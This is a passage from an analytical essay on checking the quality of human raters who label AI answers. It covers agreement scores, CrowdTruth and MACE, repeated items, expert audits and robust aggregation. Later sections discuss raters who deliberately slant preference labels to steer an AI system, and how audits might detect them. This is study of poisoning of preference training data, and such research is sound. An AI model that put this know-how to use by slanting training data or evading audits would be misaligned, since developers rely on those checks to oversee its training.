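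Low scores of this kind are common. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) computed each rater's kappa against the majority label in three datasets, which covered hate speech, sentiment and emotion. On whether a comment expressed disgust, 27 of 82 raters scored below 0.3. On sentiment, about a third of nearly 1,500 raters had very low agreement. The scores are probably slightly inflated, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

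The same 82 raters also labelled joy, and most of them matched the majority about equally well. If a third of them had been careless, their scores for joy should have been lower too. Part of the contrast may come from kappa itself, which falls quickly when one label is rare. Suppose the majority marks five comments in 100 as disgusted, and a rater marks three of those five and two others. She agrees with the majority on 96% of the comments, but her kappa is only 0.58.

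### CrowdTruth and MACE

Researchers who value disagreement still need some way to find spam raters. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, set out a method that tries to avoid blaming raters for ambiguous items. It scores each rater as a product:

quality = (agreement with other raters) × (agreement with the pooled label)

The first factor averages the rater's similarity to every other person who labelled the same items. The second compares her labels with the combined labels of everyone else. When each rater chooses one option, two raters have a similarity of 1 if they choose the same option and 0 if they do not. Both factors are averages that give less weight to items on which raters disagree, and the first also gives less weight to raters with low quality scores. Because the scores for raters and items depend on each other, the program starts every score at 1 and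 recalculates them until they stop changing.

*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) illustrates the effect with 20 raters. If 19 choose A and one chooses B, CrowdTruth heavily penalises the rater who chose B, but if the raters split evenly, none is penalised much. On a first pass through the formulas, the lopsided item has a weight of 0.90 and the evenly split item 0.47.

The honest dissenter's score therefore depends on her colleagues. Suppose 19 other raters label the same 100 replies, and all of them call the 30 contested replies safe. On a first pass the dissenter scores about 0.52. The clicker, put in her place, scores 0.67, so the method wrongly ranks the clicker above her, as raw agreement does. Now suppose that seven of the 19 share the dissenter's view of those 30 replies. The majority labels stay the same, but her score rises to about 0.81 and the clicker's falls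 to 0.54.

CrowdTruth thus protects a minority view if enough raters in the pool share it, but does little for a rater whose view no one else shares. Aroyo and Welty accepted this in their earlier version of the method. Although they wanted to encourage disagreement, they labelled a rater as low quality if she kept disagreeing with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other rater.

A different approach is to model how raters produce their labels. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, wanted to identify raters who choose bad labels to maximise their pay, without an answer key. As Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues explain in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), MACE assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true answer or spams. The chance that she gives label a is

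P(a) = θ × [1 if a is the true answer, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ζ(a)

where θ is her competence and ζ(a) is how often she picks a when she spams. The program sees only the labels. It searches for the true answers, competences and spamming habits that together explain them best. Developers normally use the competences to weight raters' votes, but some have removed raters who fell below a cutoff.

If the program settles on the majority's labels as the true answers, the best fit for the clicker is a competence of 0 and a habit of always choosing "safe". The best fit for the dissenter is a competence of 0.625 and a habit of always choosing "unsafe". Under that fit, she spams on 37.5% of the replies, which reproduces her record of marking 30 of the 80 safe replies and all 20 of the unsafe ones as "unsafe". The rater who flips a coin on half the replies has a competence of about 0.5.

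MACE therefore ranks these raters in a sensible order. But the model has no category for a rater who read a reply and reached a different conclusion, so it classes 30 considered judgments as spam. In tests on real raters, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found that MACE, CrowdTruth and a filter based on kappa often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

### People whom the majority outvotes

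These scores may most penalise the raters with the most relevant knowledge. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a group that a comment may demean are usually well placed to judge whether it is offensive, because they bear the harm and have the most relevant experience of it. They cite a study of gang-related tweets by Patton and colleagues, in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than other raters.

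Raters from a small group can rarely outvote the others. If a group makes up a tenth of the rater pool and five randomly chosen raters label each comment, 59% of comments have no rater from the group, and fewer than 1% have the three needed for a majority. Other people therefore decide the label on nearly every comment about the group, and a developer then uses that label to grade the group's members.

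The differences between raters are at least partly systematic. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used a model to predict each rater's ratings from the text, and its average error fell from 0.88 to 0.69 points on a 0-to-4 scale when they added the rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey. This information would be of little use if raters had clicked at random. The most informative single detail was whether the rater thought toxic comments were a problem online, followed by the rater's race.

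Race and other group labels are a poor guide to which individual raters will score badly. In the sentiment data, Prabhakaran and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. The gap was statistically significant, but scores varied far more within each group than between the two averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White rater would outscore a randomly chosen Black rater only about 55% of the time. They found no significant differences by gender or political affiliation. A filter on agreement would therefore shift the racial mix of this pool a little, but most of the people it removed would differ from the majority for reasons other than race.

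Majority labels can also be inconsistent with each other. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, imagine two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different raters. Most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second do not, so the model learns opposite labels for similar content. If 60% of all raters object to a phrase and three raters label each sentence, about 35% of the sentences that contain it will get the label "not offensive". A rater who applies one standard will then disagree with some of the majority labels, whichever standard she holds. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues prefer to train models on each rater's labels separately, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping like-minded raters.

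The newest broad statement of this view is *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from seven research conferences. Munir and colleagues argue that high agreement scores require a developer to eliminate divergent raters or labels, so that the developer mistakes manufactured consensus for quality. The claim that this elimination is required is too strong, because agreement also rises when a developer chooses clearer items or fixes confusing instructions. But dropping raters raises the score quickly, and the score does not show which method the developer used. Munir and colleagues add that workers who fear losing pay suppress their own views and guess what the client wants.

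### Errors that most raters share

The majority can also be wrong about a fact. Suppose the courteous letter to the landlord cites a housing law that does not exist. Nine raters find the letter convincing and choose it. The tenth looks up the law, finds nothing and chooses the blunt letter. Her agreement score falls because she did the task more carefully than the others.

Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If each rater independently misses a false statement 30% of the time, a majority of five will miss it about 16% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as its confident tone, the majority will miss it as often as a single rater does. Agreement will be higher in the second case, although the labels are worse.

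Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found errors of this kind among raters who had passed the usual checks. They hired Prolific workers with perfect approval records to look for ten types of error in the answers of several language models. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked the misplaced answer down more than 97% of the time. Agreement was also good, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

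In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing raters these instructions. They then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in the assertive answers. The raters also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Assertive answers also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but this alone does not show that tone caused the higher scores.

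The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledged that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. The models also dated from 2023 and made different mistakes from current ones. But the problem lies in how people read. These raters were paying attention and agreed with each other, so neither an attention check nor an agreement score would have revealed the error, and someone had to check the facts to find it.

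### Where dissent is a mistake

None of these researchers defends every unusual label. Plank accepts that some questions have a single true answer, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein write that when nearly everyone agrees on a task with a clear answer, the rest were probably not paying attention. They add that on subjective tasks, only some dissenters are better informed. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect some low scores to come from raters who misunderstood the task or worked carelessly.

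Developers can go further and reply that they often do not want the rater's opinion at all. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained a system to recognise hateful, violent and other unwanted text. The researchers found that vague instructions forced raters to rely on personal judgment, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training. So they wrote detailed definitions and regularly discussed borderline cases, and those where raters and OpenAI's own reviewers disagreed, to clarify the instructions.

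OpenAI also gave up raw agreement as a measure of quality. Only about 0.04% of the prompts it sampled involved self-harm, so a rater who never marked anything as self-harm would be right on 99.96% of them. For each category, reviewers instead examined ten items that had received the label and ten that the model rated as likely to belong in the category. They scored the raters' labels by F1, which is high only if raters catch most of the unwanted items and raise few false alarms. If a category scored badly, OpenAI could retrain the raters on it.

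This serves a different purpose from the practice that Aroyo and Welty criticised, though the two may look alike. Aroyo and Welty wanted to know what a sentence means to its readers, and a rule that overrides the readers distorts the answer. OpenAI wanted a system that applies its own policy. The company is the authority on that policy, so a rater who substitutes her own definition of hatred has made a mistake under the instructions. Her objection to the policy may still be right, and the company might do well to hear it, but a label is a poor way to communicate it.

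Whether dissent counts as an error therefore depends on what the developer asked and on who or what could settle the answer. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls a livestock competition in which the average guess of an ox's weight was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Anyone could check the crowd's guess by weighing the ox, but no measurement can settle whether a comment expresses gratitude or approval. Where a measurement or a reference book can settle the answer, a developer should use it instead of a vote among raters, which may be wrong. Whoever wrote a policy can settle questions about it. If the developer asked which answer a rater finds more useful or more offensive, the rater's sincere reply is the information it asked for, even if few people agree.

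Most of the evidence for harm from agreement filters comes from labels on hate speech, emotion and sentiment, which are mostly matters of judgment. Comparisons of AI answers mix judgment with questions of fact and policy. In the landlord example, a rater can look up whether the law exists, and the developer's policy covers how far the assistant may go in threatening a court claim, but whether courtesy or bluntness works better on landlords is a matter of judgment. The rater answers all of this with one click, so her agreement score cannot show which part she disagreed about.

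Asking about each part separately would help only up to a point. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt, the raters correctly marked it down for irrelevance. They also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge facts without regard to the prompt.

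## The view that raters should be compared with themselves

Gold items compare a rater with an answer key, and agreement scores compare her with other raters. Some researchers argue that before checking whether she agrees with her colleagues, a developer should compare her own ratings of the same item to see whether she has a settled judgment at all. One rater gave the same correct explanation of geocaching 89 points out of 100 on one occasion and 15 on another.

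Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue for this view at length in *Position*. They accept that careful people can disagree for good reasons, but they think that both those who filter out disagreement and those who defend it assume that every label records a preference. In their view, a developer has to check that assumption before deciding whether to average the labels, model each rater separately or drop any raters.

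### Answers without settled opinions

The argument comes from survey research and psychology. Ghafouri and colleagues recount a 1964 study in which Converse compared the answers people gave to the same political questions months apart. On several issues the two sets of answers were barely related, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can sharply change a survey's results.

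Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People often have real reasons for a choice but no ready-made ranking, so they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may choose option A over option B but give B the higher score. People also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

A rater comparing the two letters to the landlord could do the same, picking the courteous draft when she is thinking about good manners and the blunt one when she is thinking about the deposit. Both choices are sincere, but the developer can't infer much from either about what she would choose next week.

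Ghafouri and colleagues do not claim that most labels are like this. They expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They sort raters' answers into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses from 1 to 100. Each row gives one rater's scores for the same response on different occasions.

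| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Response and scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
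| Measurement artifact | A misread or misunderstood task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 | Train on it and represent differences between raters |

### How often raters contradicted themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software to find similar texts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

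These percentages overstate how often raters changed their minds. In PRISM, the two responses were the same in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, the rater scored two different responses to similar or identical prompts, and one response may have been better. The total number of PRISM pairs is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives it as 43,933 at the same similarity threshold. The 136 pairs would be 0.3% of that total.

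The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how grades are recorded at a named school, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies (44%) were cases where raters scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

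The 15-point threshold matters too. The researchers chose it because it was about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's paired scores. If such differences followed a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them would reach a threshold set this way, however large the standard deviation was. The researchers say that thresholds of 10 or 20 points gave similar results when they classified the PluriHarms answers.

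The researchers' closer analyses are more informative. In PRISM, they kept only the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same, and found that the scores differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 44 cases show that some raters give very different scores to the same text, but not how common this is, because the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency. Classifying them also required judging what the rater was thinking, as the researchers acknowledge. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and took this as support for their categories. But the pattern partly results from their method, because they classed a case as a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine a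 stable preference about such content. A rater may also have scored the greeting 10 because she was tired of stock phrases that day, which would be a sort of preference.

In PluriHarms, the researchers judged three of the seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words. The same rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases, or 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 cases, or 8%.

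An obvious objection is that these people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms had already excluded raters who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters scored unambiguous prompts sensibly. Large differences were much rarer for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor prompts (24%). But scores for the Goldman Sachs questions averaged only six, so a careless reader had little room to differ by 30 points.

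It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from wording. No PluriHarms rater scored an identical prompt twice, so nobody knows how much a rater's scores would have changed with the same wording. In the reactor pair, the version about ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher on average. Many raters may have seen a real difference between the two requests that the researchers did not. In the third pair, about finding security flaws in an app, the averages were only one point apart, although 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Some of these raters must have scored the first version higher and others the second, which looks more like instability than a shared reading of the words.

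### Consistent raters saw more harm

Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and her average harm score was −0.65. A developer who dropped the inconsistent raters would therefore get stricter labels, and probably a more cautious assistant.

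This analysis used a different measure of consistency from the repeated scores above. The researchers had language models sort the prompts into themes, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = (variance of her scores within the theme) / (variance expected for random sets of prompts she scored)

A value near 0 means that the rater gave similar scores to all the prompts on a theme. A value near 1 means that her scores varied as much within the theme as across everything she rated, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

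But a rater can have a high inconsistency value because she distinguishes between prompts. Suppose one theme contains three questions about the history of weapons and three requests for instructions to build them. One rater dislikes the whole subject and gives all six prompts 90. Another gives the history questions 10 and the instructions 90, and separates prompts in the same way in every other theme. The first rater's inconsistency on this theme is 0 and the second's is about 1, although the second would give the same scores next week. Their average scores are 90 and 50. The measure can therefore link consistency with strictness even when every rater is stable. How much of the 13-point gap arises this way is unknown, but giving the same people the same prompts again would show how much.

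Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated a developer who draws five raters for each prompt and calls the prompt harmful if most of them score it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure. Seventeen would be about 18.6% if the simulation covered 91 prompts.

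Some of these flips would happen under any filter. When raters are closely divided on a prompt, replacing the pool with a random half of it can change the verdict of a five-person panel. Measuring how many flips the consistency filter adds would require comparing it with random halves of the same size.

The researchers found almost no link between inconsistency and a rater's race, sex, age, education or politics. This suggests that a consistency filter would not single out one demographic group, which some people fear agreement filters do. It would still disproportionately remove raters with a lenient view of harm. They may be lenient because they had not thought about the prompts, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, but leniency may also be a reasonable opinion.

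Nobody has yet tested whether the filter improves a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues take seriously the objection that models trained on human preferences already work well. They suggest that unstable labels may do little harm in ordinary use, or that training may pick up the reliable patterns despite the noise. They add that the evaluations may be misleading, because the people who judge the finished models could have the same weaknesses as the people who trained them.

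### Showing a rater the same item again

The simplest check on stability is to slip some items into a rater's work twice and see whether her labels match. Liu and colleagues, who proved the results on bonuses described earlier, propose this to measure how careful she is and call it self-consistency monitoring.

As before, θ is the share of items that a rater judges with full attention, and she flips a coin on the rest. When she flips a coin, her second label matches the first half the time. When she pays attention, she may still change her mind, so the chance of a match is 1 − δ/2. The number δ runs from 0, for a rater who always repeats her considered judgment, to 1, for one whose careful labels are no more stable than coin flips. The overall chance of a match is

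θ × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − θ) × ½ = ½ + θ × (1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0, a rater who is careful on 80% of items will match herself 90% of the time. The developer can calculate θ from the match rate without knowing which answer is better.

The formula assumes that she treats an item the same way both times, either reading it carefully twice or guessing twice. If she decides afresh each time whether to read carefully, θ has to be squared, because she can repeat a considered judgment only if she was careful both times. The rater who is careful on 80% of items would then match herself 82% of the time, and a developer using the original formula would conclude that she was careful on only 64%.

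The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same items. The chance that the rater matches the expert is ½ + θ × c/2, where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (p_e − ½), p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and p_e is the chance that the expert does. If careful people are evenly split on an item, p is ½ and the item can't be used to measure the rater's effort, however good the expert is.

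Liu and colleagues show that repeats are more informative than the expert's labels, and so require fewer items, when a fully careful rater matches her own earlier label more often than she matches the expert (1 − δ > c). The table gives the number of items each method needs to estimate θ with a standard error of ten percentage points, for a rater who is careful on 90% of items.

| How often a fully careful rater would match | Items needed |
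|---|---|
| 99% | 23 |
| 90% | 75 |
| 73% | about 390 |
| 68% | about 690 |

On ordinary comparisons, an expert might agree with a careful rater 73% of the time, the rate at which InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other. Checking raters with repeated items would then be far cheaper than checking them against an expert, if careful raters nearly always repeated their answers. Liu and colleagues consider a small δ natural, but they did not measure it. In their main simulation of bonuses they set δ to 0.02, which means a careful rater contradicts herself on one item in 100, and they also tried values up to 0.20.

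Real raters may be much less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people chose which of two AI responses they would rather receive. Ten participants judged some of the pairs again after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

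If these ten people were fully careful, their match rate implies a δ of 0.64. Repeats would then need about 690 items in the example above, more than checks against an expert who matched careful raters 73% of the time. The estimate is rough because the study was small, with a margin of error of at least 11 points, and some participants may have been careless. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer the second time would have counted as a change. But even a match rate of 79%, at the top of that margin, is well below 99%.

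Such instability makes it risky to remove raters who fail to repeat themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a developer used 20 repeats and required 16 matches, fewer than 1% of raters who click at random would pass, but only 18% of careful raters who match themselves 68% of the time would pass. If the developer required 13 matches, 71% of these careful raters would pass, but so would 13% of the random clickers.

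A changed label may also contain useful information. Someone who picks the same response 80% of the time, and the other response the rest of the time, will match herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). She has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such labels can be defensible. They would treat her differently from someone with no preference, or from someone whose choice depends on which answer appears first. A short test of repeats cannot tell these three people apart, because their match rates may be similar.

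### Who passes

Comparing raters with themselves can distinguish an honest dissenter from a careless rater, which agreement scores could not do. The dissenter who marked 30 of the majority's 80 "safe" replies as unsafe had almost the same kappa as a rater who flipped a coin on half the replies. The match rates below assume that raters see all the replies again, that considered judgments never change, and that the half-careless rater flips a coin on the same replies both times. The last rater privately thinks the 30 replies are safe, but marks them unsafe to make the AI system stricter.

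| Rater | Kappa with the majority | Matches her own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest dissenter | 0.40 | 100% |
| Shares the majority's view but flips a coin on half the replies | 0.39 | 75% |
| Flips a coin on every reply | 0 | 50% |
| Always clicks "safe" | 0 | 100% |
| Slants her labels towards "unsafe" | 0.40 | 100% |

The dissenter now clearly outscores the half-careless rater and, unlike under CrowdTruth, she passes even if nobody else shares her opinion.

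A rater who always clicks "safe" also gets a perfect score for consistency. The match formula accounts for raters who answer at random but not for those with a fixed habit. When raters compare two answers, a developer can show the same pair again in the opposite order, as Ghafouri and colleagues do. A rater who always clicks on the right will then contradict himself every time. A single reply has no order to reverse, so the developer would need a plainly unsafe gold item to catch the rater who always clicks "safe".

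A rater may also consistently answer a different question from the one intended. If the instructions ask which answer is more helpful, one rater may take this to mean more informative and another more comforting. Each can still be consistent over time. Ghafouri and colleagues say that consistency checks cannot find this problem, and suggest clearer criteria and interviews in which raters explain how they interpret them. They also suggest an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty, so that those with no preference don't have to invent one.

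Repeats can still be useful despite these limits. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection about cost with an example in which 10,000 labels cost 50 cents each, so repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also argue that their assumption is weaker than the usual one, because they assume only that some labels fail to reflect a preference, while standard training assumes that every label reflects one. A developer can test their assumption by repeating items.

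Comparing raters with themselves does not catch a deliberate slant. A rater who votes for the tougher letter whenever a landlord is involved can apply the same rule next week without remembering her earlier answers. She may even match herself more often than an honest rater who weighs each pair afresh and sometimes changes her mind. If she does, and the developer removes raters with low match rates, slanted labels will make up a larger share of those that remain.

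## Can the checks detect a rater who slants labels on purpose?

Suppose a rater wants AI assistants to take the tenant's side in housing disputes. She reads every answer and gives her honest opinion on cooking, travel and code. She is honest about housing too when one answer is plainly better. But when two letters to a landlord are about equally good, she picks the tougher one, even if she thinks the other is slightly better.

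Each of these votes looks ordinary. If careful raters would split 60 to 40 between two letters, four in ten of them would honestly give the same label she does. A developer could notice the slant only from a pattern across many comparisons.

### Why a larger penalty does not deter her

A penalty deters misreporting only to the extent that checks flag misreporting raters more often than honest ones. Raters who click at random fail gold items far more often than honest raters do, so the threat of losing pay can deter them.

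The slanting rater misreports only on close calls, and good gold items have clear answers, so she answers them as an honest rater would and passes as often. Slanting therefore does not increase her expected loss, whether a failure would cost her $200 or $20,000. Even a small gain, such as the satisfaction of influencing an AI system, makes slanting worthwhile.

A larger penalty may even make matters worse. It still falls on honest raters who fail checks through bad luck, and some may leave for safer work. A rater who slants labels for a cause may accept the risk, or take more care than her colleagues over gold items to keep the job.

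The developer could add close calls about landlords to the gold items. The rater who slants her labels would then fail more often, but so would honest raters who disagree with the answer key. Attention checks won't catch her because she is paying attention, and she can pass repeated items by applying the same rule each time.

### What an expert audit can find out

An expert could audit a rater by judging a sample of the comparisons she labelled. Liu and colleagues worked out how many labels such an audit needs, but for careless raters rather than ones who slant their labels on purpose.

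Suppose a company wants to tell a fully careful rater from one who flips a coin on a fifth of comparisons. It can make two mistakes, passing the careless rater or failing the careful one. For any rule the company might use on n audited labels,

chance of passing the careless rater + chance of failing the careful one ≥ ½ × e^(−nD)

D measures how much the two raters' labels differ per comparison, on average. If careful raters choose the more popular answer with probability p, the partly careless rater chooses it with probability q = ½ + 0.8 × (p − ½), and

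D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table applies the bound to comparisons that all have the same p. It gives the smallest number of labels that could bring the two error rates down to a combined 10%.

| Careful rater picks the more popular answer | Partly careless rater picks it | Fewest labels to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 10 |
| 90% | 82% | 55 |
| 80% | 74% | 153 |
| 70% | 66% | 433 |
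| 60% | 58% | about 1,940 |

Close calls contain little information because a careful rater's labels on them already look much like coin flips, and evenly split comparisons contain none.

Liu and colleagues calculated the bound for four preference datasets. In three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), most comparisons were close, and reducing the errors to what the researchers considered a reasonable level took 100 to 500 audited labels per rater. The fourth, Skywork, consisted mainly of clear comparisons and needed far fewer. The figures are only a rough guide to human raters, partly because GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback.

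The figure of 100 to 500 labels is a best case, because even an auditor who knew exactly what share of careful raters would prefer each answer would need that many, and a real expert has only her own opinion. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the company assesses her weekly, an expert has to judge a few hundred comparisons each week for that rater alone. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling, though it would then need some way to check the experts.

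These numbers don't apply directly to slanted labels, because the careless rater in the model favours neither side. On 20 evenly split pairs of letters, an honest rater with no leaning and someone flipping a coin would each choose the tougher letter about ten times. The slanting rater would choose it all 20 times, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Evenly split comparisons can therefore provide strong evidence of a slant, even though they provide none of carelessness.

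To use that evidence, the developer has to group the labels by subject and check which side they favour, and an agreement score does neither. On an evenly split pair, the expert is equally likely to choose either option, so the slanting rater matches her half the time, as every other rater does.

### Auditing one subject at a time

A slanting rater agrees with an expert less often if he also votes against letters that most people find slightly better. Suppose the expert agrees with honest raters on 60% of comparisons, whatever the subject. She agrees with the slanting rater equally often on other subjects, but on only 50% of comparisons of landlord letters, which make up a tenth of the work. The slanting rater's overall agreement is then 59%.

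Suppose the developer accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants 90% power. If p₀ is the honest rater's agreement with the expert and p₁ is the slanting rater's, the number of labels required is about

n = (1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

| What the expert audits | Honest rater's agreement | Slanting rater's agreement | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of all work | 60% | 59% | about 20,600 |
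| Landlord letters only | 60% | 50% | about 210 |

Mixing in the other subjects makes the difference ten times smaller. The number of labels needed to detect it grows with the square of that factor, so the general audit needs a hundred times as many. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, that would be all her labels from almost five months. The audit of landlord letters would need only her labels on those letters from about two weeks.

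A developer that doesn't know which subject to examine could divide the work into ten equal subjects and run the smaller audit on each, but an honest rater would then have a 40% chance of failing at least one. Lowering the false alarm rate for each subject to 0.5% would reduce her overall risk to about 5%. Each subject would then need about 360 labels, or 3,600 in all, still less than a fifth of the general audit. But this works only if one of the developer's categories closely matches the subject on which a rater slants labels. If the developer files landlord letters under "correspondence" with thousands of wedding invitations, the labels on the invitations will again dilute the difference.

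False alarms can also outnumber correct flags if few raters slant their labels. Suppose ten raters in a pool of 1,000 slant their labels on landlord letters, and the developer audits everyone on that subject with a 5% false alarm rate. The audit would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 50 honest raters.

The honest raters in that calculation fail by bad luck. Other honest raters would fail however many labels the expert checked, because they disagree with her. A rater who has rented for twenty years and thinks landlords ignore courteous letters may, like the slanting rater, match the expert on only half the landlord letters. The audit compares only labels, so it can't tell these two raters apart if they give identical labels for different reasons. The expert's view may also be the unusual one, if she has never had to recover a deposit.

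A developer could ask the flagged rater to explain some of her choices, or have several experts with different backgrounds judge the same letters. Neither would prove a motive, because a dishonest rater can give the same reasons as an honest one. A failed audit is a good reason to collect more opinions on the subject, but it is only weak evidence of cheating.

### How often raters slant their labels

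Researchers who design defences against slanted labels mostly start from the possibility that raters will slant them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters might systematically misreport to promote narratives they favour, but present no case of raters doing so.

People misreport in related settings. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) cite studies in which many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk falsely claimed a required background, experience or device to get better-paid tasks. They also mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain, and interpret this as a way to gain influence over a combined forecast. Neither example shows how many raters would mislabel AI answers to promote a cause, because the workers lied about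 themselves for money and the forecasters exaggerated predictions that anyone could later check.

None of these papers measures how often raters slant labels, so the figure of ten in 1,000 is only an illustration. The rate would be hard to measure even with a developer's records, because a count of one-sided labels would include those from honest dissenters. A better study might ask the same raters for their opinions on the same answers when those opinions could not affect any AI system, and compare those opinions with their labels.

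### Combining ratings without trusting the majority

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can badly distort what one recent training method learns from a whole group. A developer that cannot identify raters who slant their labels may still be able to limit their influence.

Most ways of combining labels assume that the majority of raters are honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) drops that assumption. It considers an operator who wants to pick the best items from a large collection, such as student essays, using other people's ratings. A fraction α of the raters are reliable. The others may behave in any way, including colluding with one another and studying how the reliable raters behave. The operator does not know which raters are reliable, but can rate a few items herself.

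This approach relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing with one another, so that they form a large group with similar rankings. If 30 raters in 100 are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The operator can compare each group's rankings with her own ratings and choose the group that matches them best.

She needs her own ratings because dishonest raters can agree with one another too. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the dishonest ones could form an equally large and consistent group that ranks the items differently, and the raters' answers alone wouldn't show which group to believe.

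In practice, each person rates only a few items, and two raters will seldom rate the same one. The method therefore puts the ratings in a table, with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and estimates which items each rater would place among the best. It can fill the gaps because the reliable raters' completed rows should be similar. It then scores every row against the operator's ratings and averages the rows that score highest. It also limits how many items each rater can place among the best, so that nobody gains influence by rating a large share of the items highly.

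Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the work required of each person does not grow with the number of raters, provided there are about as many items as raters. If the operator wants the best share β of the items, and accepts a set whose average quality is up to ε lower than the true best set's, the ratings needed are of the order of

1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) for each rater, and log(1/(αβε)) / (β × ε²) for the operator

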